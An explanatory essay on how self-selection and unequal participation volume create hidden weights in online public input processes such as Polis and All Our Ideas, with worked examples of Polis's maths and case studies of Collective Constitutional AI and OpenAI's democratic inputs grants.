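# Participation volume and self-selection as hidden weights in online public input processes

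## How taking part becomes weight

An online input process collects many people's views to inform a decision. New York City has used one to ask residents for environmental ideas, Taiwan's government has used one to ask how to regulate Uber, and AI companies have begun to ask the public how their models should behave. An input process about how AI should behave, or how people should govern it, is called an *alignment assembly*. In each case a *convener* frames the question, invites people and moderates what they write. In an open process, people decide whether to take part (*self-selection*, as opposed to a random draw) and how much to do. Some people have more say than others, though no rule gives it to them, because they turned up when others didn't or stayed for a hundred questions when others left after five.

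Much of the evidence comes from Polis, an open-source program that dates from 2012. Governments in Taiwan, Finland and the Netherlands have used it, and the AI company Anthropic used it to draft principles for a language model. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyses the voting records of 119 Polis conversations and describes what participants see. They follow a link to a card with one short statement, such as "Dogs are more loyal" in Gelauff's toy conversation about pets. They press agree, disagree or pass, and the next card appears. They can't choose the next statement or reply to any of them. They can write their own statements of up to 140 characters in a box below the card, and these go out to other participants either at once or after the convener approves them. Participants can close the page after any card.

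Polis takes this freedom from an older idea, the wiki survey. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, objected that ordinary surveys require one full questionnaire from everyone, which is too much for a person willing to answer three questions and too little for one willing to answer three hundred. They proposed "greedy" surveys, which take as much or as little information as each respondent cares to give. They modeled these on Wikipedia, where allowing exactly ten edits per editor would exclude about 95% of the edits. A wiki survey also lets respondents add items for others to judge, and uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, classify their own software as a wiki survey and mention participants with hundreds or even thousands of interactions.

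Greedy collection produces very unequal contributions. Among the roughly 113,000 participants in Gelauff's data, the median person cast 28 votes in a first session. A quarter cast six or fewer, a tenth cast at most one, and another tenth cast 136 or more. These figures need some care because a single conversation, run by a German political movement, supplies almost three in ten participants. Polis also recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who switches from phone to laptop is counted as two people with fewer votes each. But news comments show a similar pattern. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) found that participation in them was most unequal on political stories, and more unequal the more popular the story. If input processes behave like comment sections, which is uncertain, the gap will be widest on the contested public questions for which conveners most want a broad response.

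### Three routes to influence

Joining is the most basic way participation becomes weight, and the easiest to overlook, because the data don't include the people who stayed away. The convener also influences who joins. For the Uber consultation in Taiwan in 2015, facilitators sent invitations to groups of taxi drivers and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a mix of regions and genders. Close to 2,000 people took part, according to Small and colleagues. People who saw an invitation but didn't join had no influence on the result.

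People who have joined can cast more votes, either in one sitting or by coming back. How many they cast depends partly on when they arrive. Someone who arrives on the first day won't see statements written on the third unless she returns, and Gelauff could find a second session for only about 8.5% of participants. Later arrivals have more statements to vote on when they join.

Writing statements works differently because an author influences what everyone else votes on. In the Uber consultation, 100 people, about one participant in twenty, wrote nearly 200 statements, of which moderators kept 98. Across Gelauff's conversations, a higher share of participants, 15.8%, wrote at least one statement. Small and colleagues acknowledge that statements from early participants collect more votes.

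The clearest example of how much authorship can matter comes from New York, where the Mayor's Office opened a wiki survey in 2010 with 25 ideas for a greener city. Respondents submitted 464 more, the office admitted 244 of them, and eight of the ten top-scoring ideas came from those 244. Salganik and Levy explain that the contributed ideas scored lower on average than the official ones, but there were many of them and they varied widely, so a few were bound to do very well. The office uploaded some of the contributed ideas in bulk after public meetings, so we can't infer from the count how many residents submitted one themselves. Conveners also still decide which submissions to admit, and in Gelauff's data they rejected about 45% of participants' statements.

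A person who writes one successful statement and leaves may well shape the outcome more than a person who votes on two hundred statements, and no vote tally will show that influence.

### A formula for effective weight

The other two routes do lend themselves to arithmetic. Call *effective weight* the influence a person has on the result, whatever the stated rules say. Suppose person *i* joins with probability *qᵢ* and, if she joins, casts *nᵢ* votes. In a pooled tally, which throws all the votes into one pile and counts them, her expected weight is

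*wᵢ = qᵢ × nᵢ*

The alternative is to work out each participant's own average first and then average over participants. Write *xᵢ* for the share of person *i*'s votes that favour one side, and *N* for the number of people who joined. Then

pooled mean = Σ *nᵢxᵢ* / Σ *nᵢ*

per-person mean = Σ *xᵢ* / *N*

Suppose 100 people take part. Ten of them cast 90 votes each, all for side A, and the other 90 cast 10 votes each, all for side B. Each side gets 900 votes, so even without cheating or miscounting, the pooled tally is 50 to 50 although 90 of the 100 participants support side B.

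The gap between the two means equals the covariance of *n* and *x* (how far volume and opinion move together) divided by the average number of votes. In the example, that is 7.2 divided by 18, or 0.4, which is the difference between 10% and 50%. If the ten heavy voters had held the same mix of opinions as the other ninety, the covariance would be zero and the two means would agree, however unequal the volume. Unequal participation therefore distorts a result only when the people who vote more also hold different opinions.

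Statisticians know the same problem from medical trials that assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. They can give equal weight to every patient or to every hospital, and *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* points out that the two answers can differ when outcomes depend on the size of the hospital, a condition known as informative cluster size. The 100-person example has the same structure, with persons in place of hospitals and votes in place of patients. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of consensus guidelines, therefore makes the weighting part of the definition of what a trial is meant to measure. Both averages are valid, but they answer different questions, and problems arise when nobody has said which question the result is supposed to answer.

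Counting every statement equally can give the opposite result from counting every conversation equally. Gelauff compared "exhaustible" conversations, where participants tend to get through most of the statements, with open-ended ones, where the list is too long for that. Conveners rejected 48.3% of all statements submitted in the exhaustible conversations and 44.8% in the open-ended ones. But the median rejection rate per conversation was 14.0% for exhaustible conversations and 30.1% for open-ended ones.

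Averaging by person corrects for how many votes each participant casts (*n*), but not for how likely each invited person is to join (*q*). Suppose that the ten heavy voters came from a group of 20 invited people, half of whom joined, and the ninety light voters came from a group of 900, of whom one in ten joined. Side A then has about 2% support among the 920 people invited, but 10% in the per-person mean and 50% in the pooled tally. The expected weight of each invited person is 0.5 × 90 = 45 in the small group and 0.1 × 10 = 1 in the large group.

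### One vote per statement, or many votes on the same items

The effect of participation volume depends on the format. In Polis, each person gets one vote per statement, so someone who casts ninety votes influences the results for ninety statements but counts only once in each.

Limiting each person to one vote per statement doesn't fully prevent heavy voters from gaining extra weight. Suppose the same 100 people join a conversation with 100 statements on which the two sides always disagree, and the software shows them statements at random. Each heavy voter votes on 90 statements and each light voter on 10. An average statement then gets votes from nine of the ten heavy voters and nine of the ninety light ones, so its tally is again 50 to 50, even though no one has voted on it twice. The distortion would disappear if everyone voted on every statement, so the length of the list matters. Gelauff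 estimates that the median participant completed 93% of the available statements in exhaustible conversations and 15% in open-ended ones. Polis also uses the votes in later calculations, which add further effects.

All Our Ideas, the website that Salganik and Levy built for wiki surveys, works by paired comparison. It shows two ideas from a pool, has the respondent pick the better one, then shows another two, for as long as the respondent likes. An idea with *w* wins and *l* losses has a live score of 100 × (*w* + 1) / (*w* + *l* + 2), which is close to its winning percentage. Every comparison counts equally, so, as Salganik and Levy say, a person who gives 100 responses has 100 times the influence of a person who gives one. Since the same idea keeps returning in new pairs, a persistent respondent can also push it up repeatedly, which Polis doesn't allow. That would have taken many comparisons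 in the New York survey, which ended with 269 active ideas. If pairs came up evenly, a given idea would appear about once in every 135 comparisons.

Salganik and Levy used a slower statistical model for their own analysis. It estimates how much each respondent values each idea, then averages over respondents, so everybody counts once. The model took about 36 hours per dataset, too long for a live website. In the two surveys they studied, its scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with the live scores, which is some evidence that participation volume needn't change a result much.

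It is weaker evidence than it looks. About 90% of the respondent-and-idea combinations had no vote, and the model estimates the missing votes from people who did vote on the idea, among whom heavy respondents are overrepresented. Salganik and Levy themselves give an example in which vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans answer more questions. The model will then overestimate how much a non-vegan who never saw "more bike racks in Manhattan" likes the idea. Giving every person one row in the table doesn't correct for this if most of the row is estimated from other people's votes.

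### Intensity, stake and knowledge

Whether the extra weight is unfair depends on what it stands for. It may stand for *intensity*, how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. In *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, Kendall and Carey (1968) describe two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of the four have only a mild preference, but Mr. Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey observe that some theorists find the case easy and would let Mr. Smith have his way even if the other three all wanted the same thing. That judgment is easier because the others know Mr. Smith and can see how tired he is, whereas a convener with a file of anonymous votes doesn't know who the voters are or how strongly they feel.

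A person's *stake* is how much the outcome affects her interests, whether or not she feels strongly about it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that power in any decision should be proportional to stakes. Equal votes are therefore right where stakes are roughly equal, which they consider it reasonable to assume in general elections. They say that feeling strongly "does not suffice" to earn additional power. They also reject John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century proposal to give educated people several votes. Mill argued that educated people understand the issues better and judge more impartially, but a person can know a great deal about a decision that doesn't affect her.

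Stake, intensity of preference and knowledge can easily diverge. In a consultation like the Uber one, a taxi driver who may lose half his income, but who has been through several reforms and expects nothing from this one, might cast eight votes between fares. A technology enthusiast who takes a taxi twice a year but finds the old rules infuriating might cast 200 in an evening. A transport economist who knows more about the subject than either, but has no strong preference, might not join. A pooled tally would then give the enthusiast 25 times the weight of the driver and give the economist none. Those weights might be roughly right as a measure of intensity, but they put the driver and the enthusiast in the wrong order on stake, and they are unrelated to knowledge. The number of votes a person casts also depends on other things, such as having a free evening.

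The literature on public input to AI allows several answers to when, if ever, hidden weight is a fair stand-in for how strongly people feel or how much they have at stake. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) calls for the will of humanity to guide powerful AI systems, and represents that will as a table with a row for every person. The paper acknowledges that any decision requires some rule for combining the rows, but takes no firm position on which rule is right.

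There are four competing views. The first is that voting and writing take time and attention, so people who do more of either show that they care more, and the result should reflect that.

The second view is that each person's input should carry the same weight, however much she takes part. *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, an essay in political philosophy, derives from fairness the principle that political power should be distributed equally. Pollsters pursue a related aim when they draw a random sample to serve as a small copy of the whole population.

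On the third view, agreement between people who otherwise disagree matters much more than the number of votes on each side. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call this the bridging hypothesis in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. Polis applies it through a score called *group-aware consensus*. The software sorts participants into *opinion groups* that voted alike, estimates each group's rate of agreement with a statement, and multiplies the rates together.

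The fourth view is that a convener who wants to know how much people care should ask them. In *Who Cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten assess two ways of asking. One is to ask respondents directly how important each proposal is to them. The other is to give each respondent the same fixed budget to buy votes for or against the proposals on a list. The price rises quadratically with the number of votes bought on a proposal, so casting many votes on one leaves less to spend on the rest.

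## Which steps in Polis reward casting more votes

Polis allows each person only one vote per statement, but people who vote on many statements can still gain weight in the calculation that turns votes into a map of opinion and then into opinion groups. In a hypothetical conversation with 100 statements, Ana votes on seven and leaves, while Ben votes on all 100.

### The vote matrix and its gaps

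The software stores the votes in a table, the *vote matrix*, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree is +1, a disagree is −1 and a pass is 0. Ben's row is full, while Ana's has seven numbers and 93 blanks.

Some votes stop counting at this point. When a convener rejects a statement that people have already voted on, Polis sets that statement's whole column to zero. Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that conveners later rejected, 11% of which were automatic votes by the statements' own authors. Polis also zeroes *meta-statements*, which collect background facts about participants, such as "I currently own a cat". These tend to come first, so zeroing them affects Ana more than Ben. If two of her seven cards are meta-statements, only five of her votes affect the map.

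The next calculation needs a number in every cell, so Polis fills each blank with the average of other people's votes on that statement. If 30 people agree with a statement, 10 disagree and 10 pass, the average is (30 − 10) / 50, or 0.4. Polis enters 0.4 for Ana if she never saw that statement.

Ana's 93 blanks add nothing to the map, because Polis *centres* the table by subtracting each column's average from every entry in the column. Where the average is 0.4, Ana's filled-in 0.4 becomes zero, an agree becomes 0.6 and a disagree becomes −1.4. Filling her blanks with averages therefore doesn't let other people vote on her behalf, even though Ben helps to set the average in every column.

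### The seven-vote threshold

Ana has cast just enough votes to be placed in an opinion group, because Polis leaves out people with fewer than seven. Small and colleagues say these people would otherwise cluster around the centre of the map, and they call the number "somewhat arbitrary", though tuned by experience. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold*, a documentation page from the non-profit behind Polis, calls it a "magic number" that is often seven and sometimes stricter.

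The seventh vote matters far more than the sixth or the eighth, because Ana has no influence on the group tallies until she casts it, and then she counts as a full member of a group.

The seven-vote threshold can exclude many participants. In the Taiwanese Uber conversation, moderation and the threshold removed more than a third of the nearly 2,000 participants from the analysis, leaving 1,238. A smaller conversation lost over half. CIVITAS-John asked the developers why on GitHub, in *Why is there 109 people voted but only 49 grouped?*, and the only reply cited the seven-vote minimum. The loss does little harm if the people who leave early think like those who stay, but otherwise the opinion groups describe only the more persistent participants.

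People who had at some point answered every statement then available stay in even with fewer than seven votes, and Gelauff mentions a further exception for very small conversations. The first exception probably keeps few people in, because someone can answer everything with six votes only while six or fewer statements are open, and the median convener in Gelauff's data started with 23. An analyst can restore the others by lowering the threshold to one vote in the project's notebooks, which are scripts for re-analysing a conversation.

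### How heavy voters turn the axes

Polis now draws its map using a standard method, *principal component analysis*. Each participant's row is a point in a space with 100 dimensions, one per statement. The method finds the line along which the points spread out the most and makes it the first axis of the map. The second axis is the line at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread. In the Uber conversation, the first axis separated people in favour of Uber from people against it, and captured 22% of the variation in the votes. The second captured 6.2% and seemed to track attitudes to regulation. Most participants supported regulation, so they didn't spread out much along that axis.

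Here volume has its largest effect. Write *dᵢⱼ* for person *i*'s vote on statement *j* after centring, which is zero if she didn't vote. The first axis gives each statement a weight *uⱼ*, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and Polis looks for the weights that maximise

Σᵢ (Σⱼ *dᵢⱼuⱼ*)²

The expression in brackets is person *i*'s position along the axis, and its square is her contribution to the total. Blanks add nothing to the expression, so it has seven terms for Ana and 100 for Ben. If each vote lies about equally far from the average, Ben adds roughly 14 times as much squared deviation as Ana. In this sense, a person's influence on the axes grows in proportion to the number of votes she casts.

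The gap can be much wider along a particular axis. Squaring the bracket multiplies votes in pairs, and the method uses these products to detect that people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with another. Only people who vote on both statements supply that information. Ana's seven votes form 21 pairs, and Ben's 100 form 4,950. If Ben's votes follow no pattern, the products mostly cancel out, and he has about 14 times Ana's pull. But if both of them vote with the same camp on everything, and all statements have equal weight, his pull is about 204 times hers, which is the square of 100/7.

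A larger example shows how this can change a map. Suppose a conversation about taxis has 50 statements on fares and 50 on safety. Ten people vote on all 100, splitting five to five on every fares statement and passing on every safety statement. Another hundred people vote on ten statements each, five on each subject, passing on fares and splitting evenly on safety. The ten and the hundred each cast 1,000 votes in total, and every statement averages zero.

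On an axis made of the fares statements, each of the ten heavy voters sits 50/√50, or about 7.1, from the centre, so together they contribute 500 to the sum of squared distances. On an axis made of the safety statements, each of the hundred light voters sits 5/√50, or about 0.7, from the centre, and together they contribute 50. The first axis of the map will therefore show the disagreement among the ten heavy voters, and the second will show the disagreement among the hundred light voters. If the heavy voters had a second disagreement as consistent as their first, it would take the second axis, and the light voters' disagreement wouldn't appear on the map.

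In real conversations, heavy voters may disagree about the same things as everyone else, and then their extra votes make the main axis clearer without changing its direction. As with pooled tallies, the risk comes when heavy voters differ from the rest, but here it's enough for them to be divided over different questions.

It is less clear whether people below the seven-vote threshold still affect the axes. Small and colleagues write that the software removes these people from the conversation, and they describe this step before the projection, which suggests that the software ignores them from then on. The Computational Democracy Project's page says only that they are left out of the clustering and the report. The best available evidence in code comes from Polis Community's *API Reference*, which documents Red Dwarf, an independent reconstruction of the Polis calculation in Python. Red Dwarf's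 function for the filter it says Polis uses before drawing the axes only zeroes the rejected statements. A separate function selects the people with enough votes for clustering.

People with fewer than seven votes probably still affect the axes, although Red Dwarf is a version of Polis written by other programmers and could be wrong about this. Their effect would be small in any case. The 760 or so people left out of the Uber analysis had at most six usable votes each, or at most about 4,600 in total, while the 1,238 who remained had at least 8,666.

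Red Dwarf also keeps these people's votes when it identifies statements with broad support across the whole conversation. But CIVITAS-John found that the Polis report's tallies for individual statements covered only 49 people, so a convener who relies on the report may never see the missing votes.

### What the scaling factor gives back

Someone with many blanks lands near the centre of the map even if her opinions are extreme, because she has so few terms to add up. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's position by

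√(*C* / *Cₚ*)

where *C* is the number of statements and *Cₚ* is the number that the person voted on. With 100 statements, Ben's factor is 1. A participant with 25 votes gets a factor of 2, and Ana, with seven, gets about 3.8.

This only partly closes the gap. Suppose again that Ana and Ben always vote with the same camp, that each of their votes is 1 away from the average, and that all 100 statements have the same weight on the axis, so each weight is 1/√100, or 0.1. Ben stays at 10, Ana moves from 0.7 to about 2.6, and the participant with 25 votes moves from 2.5 to 5. In general, a consistent voter who casts *n* votes ends up √*n* from the centre, because *n*/√*C* times √(*C*/*n*) is √*n*.

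Multiplying by *C*/*Cₚ* without the square root would have put all three at 10. Small and colleagues tested that version and found it too aggressive early on, since it assumes that a person's first few votes predict the rest. That worry seems reasonable, because seven agrees in a row may come from a committed supporter or from someone who happened to draw seven easy statements, and the software has no way to distinguish them. For people whose votes follow no pattern, the square root is about right. Their typical distance from the centre grows with √*n* before the correction, and is about the same after it however many votes they cast.

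The correction also comes after the axes are set, so it moves Ana on the map without reducing Ben's larger influence on the axes.

Small and colleagues report two problems with the factor, with opposite effects. One is a bug that counted rejected statements as though everyone had voted on them. Suppose the convener had rejected another 100 statements in Ana's conversation. If *C* includes those too, her factor would be √(200/107), or about 1.4, and she would stay much closer to the centre than she should. The developers said in 2021 that a later release would fix this. Heavy moderation isn't unusual. In the Uber conversation, for example, moderators rejected about half of the statements.

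Polis also tends to show the most divisive statements first, so Ana's seven votes reveal more about her position than seven votes on random statements would. A factor of 3.8 may therefore place her too far from the center.

### One point per person in the clustering

Polis next uses *k-means* to sort the points on the map into opinion groups. This method places *K* centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Polis first makes 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data it has to send when it updates the picture. It then merges these into two to five groups, choosing the number with the *silhouette coefficient*, which compares how close people are to their own group with how far they are from the others. Polis adopts a number only after it has scored best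 at least four times in a row, so that the picture doesn't keep changing.

K-means treats each participant as one point, so Ben's 93 extra votes give him no more weight than Ana in this step. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes k-means as old, simple and limited in the patterns it can find, and says there is no one right way to find opinion groups.

This equality holds only once the map is fixed, however. A group's centre is the average position of its members, so Ben, at 10, shifts it further than Ana, at 2.6. The axes also determine which people look alike. In the example about fares and safety, the corrected map has five people at each end of the first axis and fifty at each end of the second. K-means could well report four opinion groups, two with fifty members and two with five. Group-aware consensus counts all groups equally, so a group of five has as much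 weight as a group of fifty.

The order in which votes arrive may also affect the groups. Polis recalculates them while the conversation is running, starting each time from the previous result. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups in 112 conversations from the final votes alone. The recomputed number matched the reported one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recomputed numbers are better, but the differences show that the reported groups depend on more than the final votes. Early voters may therefore be able to influence the groups in a way that later ones can't.

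### Routing lets early votes choose later questions

Ana answers only seven statements, so it matters which seven. Polis makes that choice through *routing*, a weighted lottery that it runs each time a participant is ready for another card. For a statement with *A* agrees, *P* passes and *S* votes in all, the weight is

priority = [*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

where

*a* = (*A* + 1) / (*S* + 2) and *p* = (*P* + 1) / (*S* + 2)

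The values *a* and *p* are estimates of how often people agree and pass. Both are one half before anyone votes. *E*, the statement's *extremity*, is the distance from the centre of the map to an imaginary participant who agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. The last term is a bonus for new statements that starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen. A statement's chance of being shown next is its priority divided by the total priority of the statements the participant could still be shown.

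The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that the developers want to show statements that predict where people fall on the map, that may build consensus or that are new. They want to hold back statements that get many passes, since these may be unclear or irrelevant. The page also mentions a dispute over whether expert statements get passes because they use technical language. If they do, an expert's statement may reach fewer people because the first few didn't understand it.

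A statement's first five votes can greatly change how often Polis shows it. Suppose three new statements start with the same priority, with extremity held at zero. After five votes, the priority is about 13.5 for a statement everyone agreed with, 0.37 for one everyone disagreed with, and 0.01 for one everyone passed on. A later participant's next card is then 36 times as likely to be the agreed statement as the disagreed one, and about 1,300 times as likely to be the agreed statement as the passed one. A low-priority statement can recover only through votes that raise its priority, but it collects few votes because it is rarely shown.

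The gap in priority between statements people agree with and statements they disagree with widens as votes come in. Gelauff calculates that, at equal extremity, a statement with ten agrees has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagrees, and that the ratio reaches 961 at thirty votes each. Participants will therefore tend to see statements that earlier participants liked. A proposal that most people would reject may get too few votes to show how unpopular it is.

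Casting more votes gives a participant more influence over this lottery, since Ben's 100 votes change the priorities of 100 statements and Ana's change seven. Timing also matters, because the fifth vote on a statement moves its estimates much more than the five-hundredth. Someone who casts fifty votes on the first morning can therefore have more influence over which statements other people see than someone who casts a hundred on the last evening. Votes from people who leave before the seven-vote threshold also affect the lottery, because the formula uses votes from all participants.

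Routing affects light participants the most. Ben will answer every statement whatever the order, while Ana's seven come from a selection that earlier voters have shaped. Extremity also creates a feedback loop. Heavy voters influence the axes most, and Polis gives higher priority to statements far out along those axes, so people like Ana use their few votes on the questions that divided the heavy voters.

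None of this applies to every Polis conversation. The Uber consultation took place before routing existed, and until January 2018 every statement had the same priority. A fault in the code made priorities uniform again from March 2025 to July 2026. During those months, early votes didn't determine what later participants saw, and statements gained no advantage from agreement or from being new. In a pool of one new statement and 99 evenly divided statements with twenty votes each, all equal in extremity, the formula gives the new statement about a 9% chance of being shown next, compared with 1% under the fault.

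In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. That may be because routing favours popular statements, or because people mostly write things that others can accept. If researchers can establish which conversations ran under the fault, as Gelauff suggests, comparing them with the rest could help to show which explanation is right.

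### Authors and early statements

When a participant writes a statement, Polis assumes they support it and automatically records an agree vote for them. They can't vote on it themselves. The exported data includes these automatic votes. If they also count towards the seven-vote threshold for entering an opinion group, which seems likely, someone who writes three statements needs only four more votes to enter one.

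The assumption that people agree with the statements they submit may often be wrong. Gelauff used people's earlier votes to predict whether they agreed with their own statements, based on how others had voted on both the earlier statements and the new one. This was possible for 6,980 statements, and the method predicted that the author disagreed with 18.5% of them. People might write such a statement to test an opposing view or to express what they think the other side believes. Some of these predictions must be wrong, so 18.5% shouldn't be taken as the actual rate. One extra agree vote matters on a statement with only five votes, though hardly at all on one with 500.

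Early statements have a more lasting advantage, because the extra votes they collect affect the map as well as their own tallies. A statement with few votes has a column that is mostly zeros after centring, so it adds little to the spread that determines the axes. If two statements divide opinion equally but one has 400 votes and the other 40, the first contributes ten times as much squared deviation. The scaling factor corrects the positions of people who cast few votes, but Small and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes no similar adjustment for statements.

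The bonus for new statements reduces this advantage when routing works, but it can't collect votes from people who have already left. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* describes another remedy. Conveners of a two-week conversation can stop accepting statements after the first week, so that every statement has at least a week to collect votes. The results are more complete, but people who arrive in the second week can vote but not submit statements of their own.

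For Ana and Ben, the steps compare as follows.

| Step | Ana, 7 votes | Ben, 100 votes | Effect of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote matrix | Counts once on 7 statements | Counts once on 100 statements | Adds weight across statements, but not within one |
| Filling gaps and centring | 93 blanks become zero | No blanks | Unchanged: blanks add nothing |
| Seven-vote threshold | Just included | Included | Adds weight at the seventh vote, then none |
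| Drawing the axes | 7 votes, 21 pairs | 100 votes, 4,950 pairs | Adds weight, at least roughly in proportion to votes |
| Scaling factor | Position × 3.8 | Position × 1 | Removes part of the advantage in position, but none in the axes |
| Clustering | One point | One point | Unchanged, given the map |
| Routing, when it works | Changes the priority of 7 statements | Changes the priority of 100 statements | Adds weight, most of all for early votes |
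| Writing a statement | One automatic agree for each | One automatic agree for each | Adds a vote, and early statements affect the map more |

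## Who took part in public input on AI, and how their votes counted

Conveners can limit the advantages of heavy voters before anyone votes by recruiting a sample instead of posting an open link, and by setting how much work each person does. Several of the larger public input processes on AI have done one or both, but they still left some people out, and the organisers kept a good deal of influence.

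### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the American public to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models with *Constitutional AI*, in which a grader model picks whichever of two responses to a prompt better fits a written principle. The full list of principles is the *constitution*. Anthropic's employees had put together the existing constitution. The new project would draft one from public votes in Polis and train a model on it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes the project as an alignment assembly.

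Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the survey firm PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography, but that its tools didn't allow matching on race. Anthropic's blog post on the project, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists recruitment methods that the team considered and rejected, including social media advertisements, the team's own contacts, and starting from groups such as Black in AI and letting members bring in others. All of these would have favoured people who already cared about the subject.

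The team then brought some of that back by screening candidates with two multiple-choice questions. Only those who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the previous month and read news about it in the previous four months could take part. In pilots without the screen, people were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the screen wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023.

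That figure is weak support because it's much easier to have heard of ChatGPT than to have recently talked and read about it, so the screen probably removed many of the 58% as well. In the formula for effective weight, everyone who failed the screen has a *q* of zero. Matching on age and income can't correct for this, since a retired person who follows AI news then stands in for retired people who don't. The two groups may want the same things from a chatbot, but the process could not test this. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) calls the sample "roughly representative", which seems fair for the four traits but too strong for interest in AI.

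#### Thirty votes before the first statement

The team also changed Polis so that participants could write a statement only after casting 30 votes, or after voting on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. This was meant to reduce duplicates and nonsense, but it also meant that only fairly persistent people could write statements. The median first session in Gelauff's data was 28 votes, so the same rule could have kept about half of those participants from writing anything.

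Participants cast 38,252 votes. Both accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes divided by 1,002 participants is about 38. An average of 34 would fit about 1,125 people, so it may come from a count made before the team removed invalid participants. Dividing the votes by the 1,127 statements that participants submitted also gives about 34.

Neither average shows how unequal participation was. If 900 people had cast 30 votes each and the other 102 about 110 each, the total would be the same as if everyone had cast 38, but a tenth of the participants would have supplied 29% of the votes. The 30-vote rule didn't prevent this, because it set no upper limit and people who didn't want to write anything could still leave after only five votes. The anonymised votes are public, so an analyst could calculate the actual spread.

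#### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements on its own, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand. It kept 275 statements, about a quarter of those submitted, whereas conveners in Gelauff's conversations accepted more than half. Moderators removed duplicates, hateful or meaningless statements, and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could.

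Even if every vote had been on one of the 275 remaining statements, the average participant would have voted on only 14% of them, close to the 15% that Gelauff estimates for the median participant in open-ended conversations. Despite the careful recruitment, many votes were therefore missing, so the later steps in Polis that favour heavy voters could still affect the results.

The organisers wrote 21 *seed statements* to start the conversation. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that these made a material difference, because there were eventually 275 statements and only the first few voters were more likely to see the seeds. But seeds are open for voting from the start, and early statements tend to collect more votes. At least three of the 21 reappear in the finished constitution, reworded or merged with similar statements: those on human rights, racist or sexist remarks, and giving information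 only with high confidence. The researchers list three more among the statements they merged with others. People may well have voted for these ideas because they liked them, and participants might have proposed them anyway, but six out of 21 is a large share if the seeds made little difference.

Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, and the team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. It went down the list until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The team matched that number to make the two constitutions comparable and to reduce the risk of training going wrong, so the votes did not affect how many ideas were included. The cut-off fell at a score of 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it. A longer constitution would have included ideas with less support.

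Next, three people separately looked for statements that expressed the same idea, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They merged these statements because Polis shows people different statements, so some participants had probably submitted an idea without knowing that others already had. Ten statements about bias and objectivity became four, and three about racism and sexism became one, so repeated ideas gained no extra weight.

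Anthropic admits to doubts about merging duplicate statements, since keeping them might have preserved majority opinion better. The doubts are reasonable, because merging treats ten people who independently write the same thing the same as one person who writes it ten times, even though we learn much more about what is on people's minds from the ten. The team also gave no extra weight to statements that people considered more important, which Huang and colleagues name as a limitation.

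To test the effect of the public's principles, the team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The two models scored almost the same in language (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

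On questions from political opinion surveys, both models resembled liberal Americans more than conservative ones, so public input didn't noticeably change the balance between the two groups. The model with the public constitution was two to three percentage points less similar to every political group than the other model was. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it refused to answer more often. That would be consistent with participants' request for an impartial chatbot, which need not share their opinions.

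### What OpenAI's grant teams learned

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to design experimental processes for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI did not intend to be bound by the results. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, and OpenAI wanted the participants to form a "broadly representative group".

OpenAI's call for proposals asked for equal representation, but a footnote said that questions about minority groups might need more participants from those groups, and questions about children might need teachers and psychologists. The first exception is close to weighting by stake and the second to weighting by knowledge. OpenAI also said it would look at whether a process let smaller groups influence matters of significant concern to them. It left the teams to work out how to combine equal representation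 with these exceptions.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarizes the findings of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries. Some teams noticed that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of AI models' behavior in general. Self-selection distorts the result here because people who are easy to reach hold different opinions from the rest. Suppose two thirds of a population are easy to reach online and 60% of them approve of a rule, while only 40% of the others do. An online sample drawn only from the easy-to-reach group would show 60% approval, although the true figure is about 53%. Collecting more votes from that group would not correct this error.

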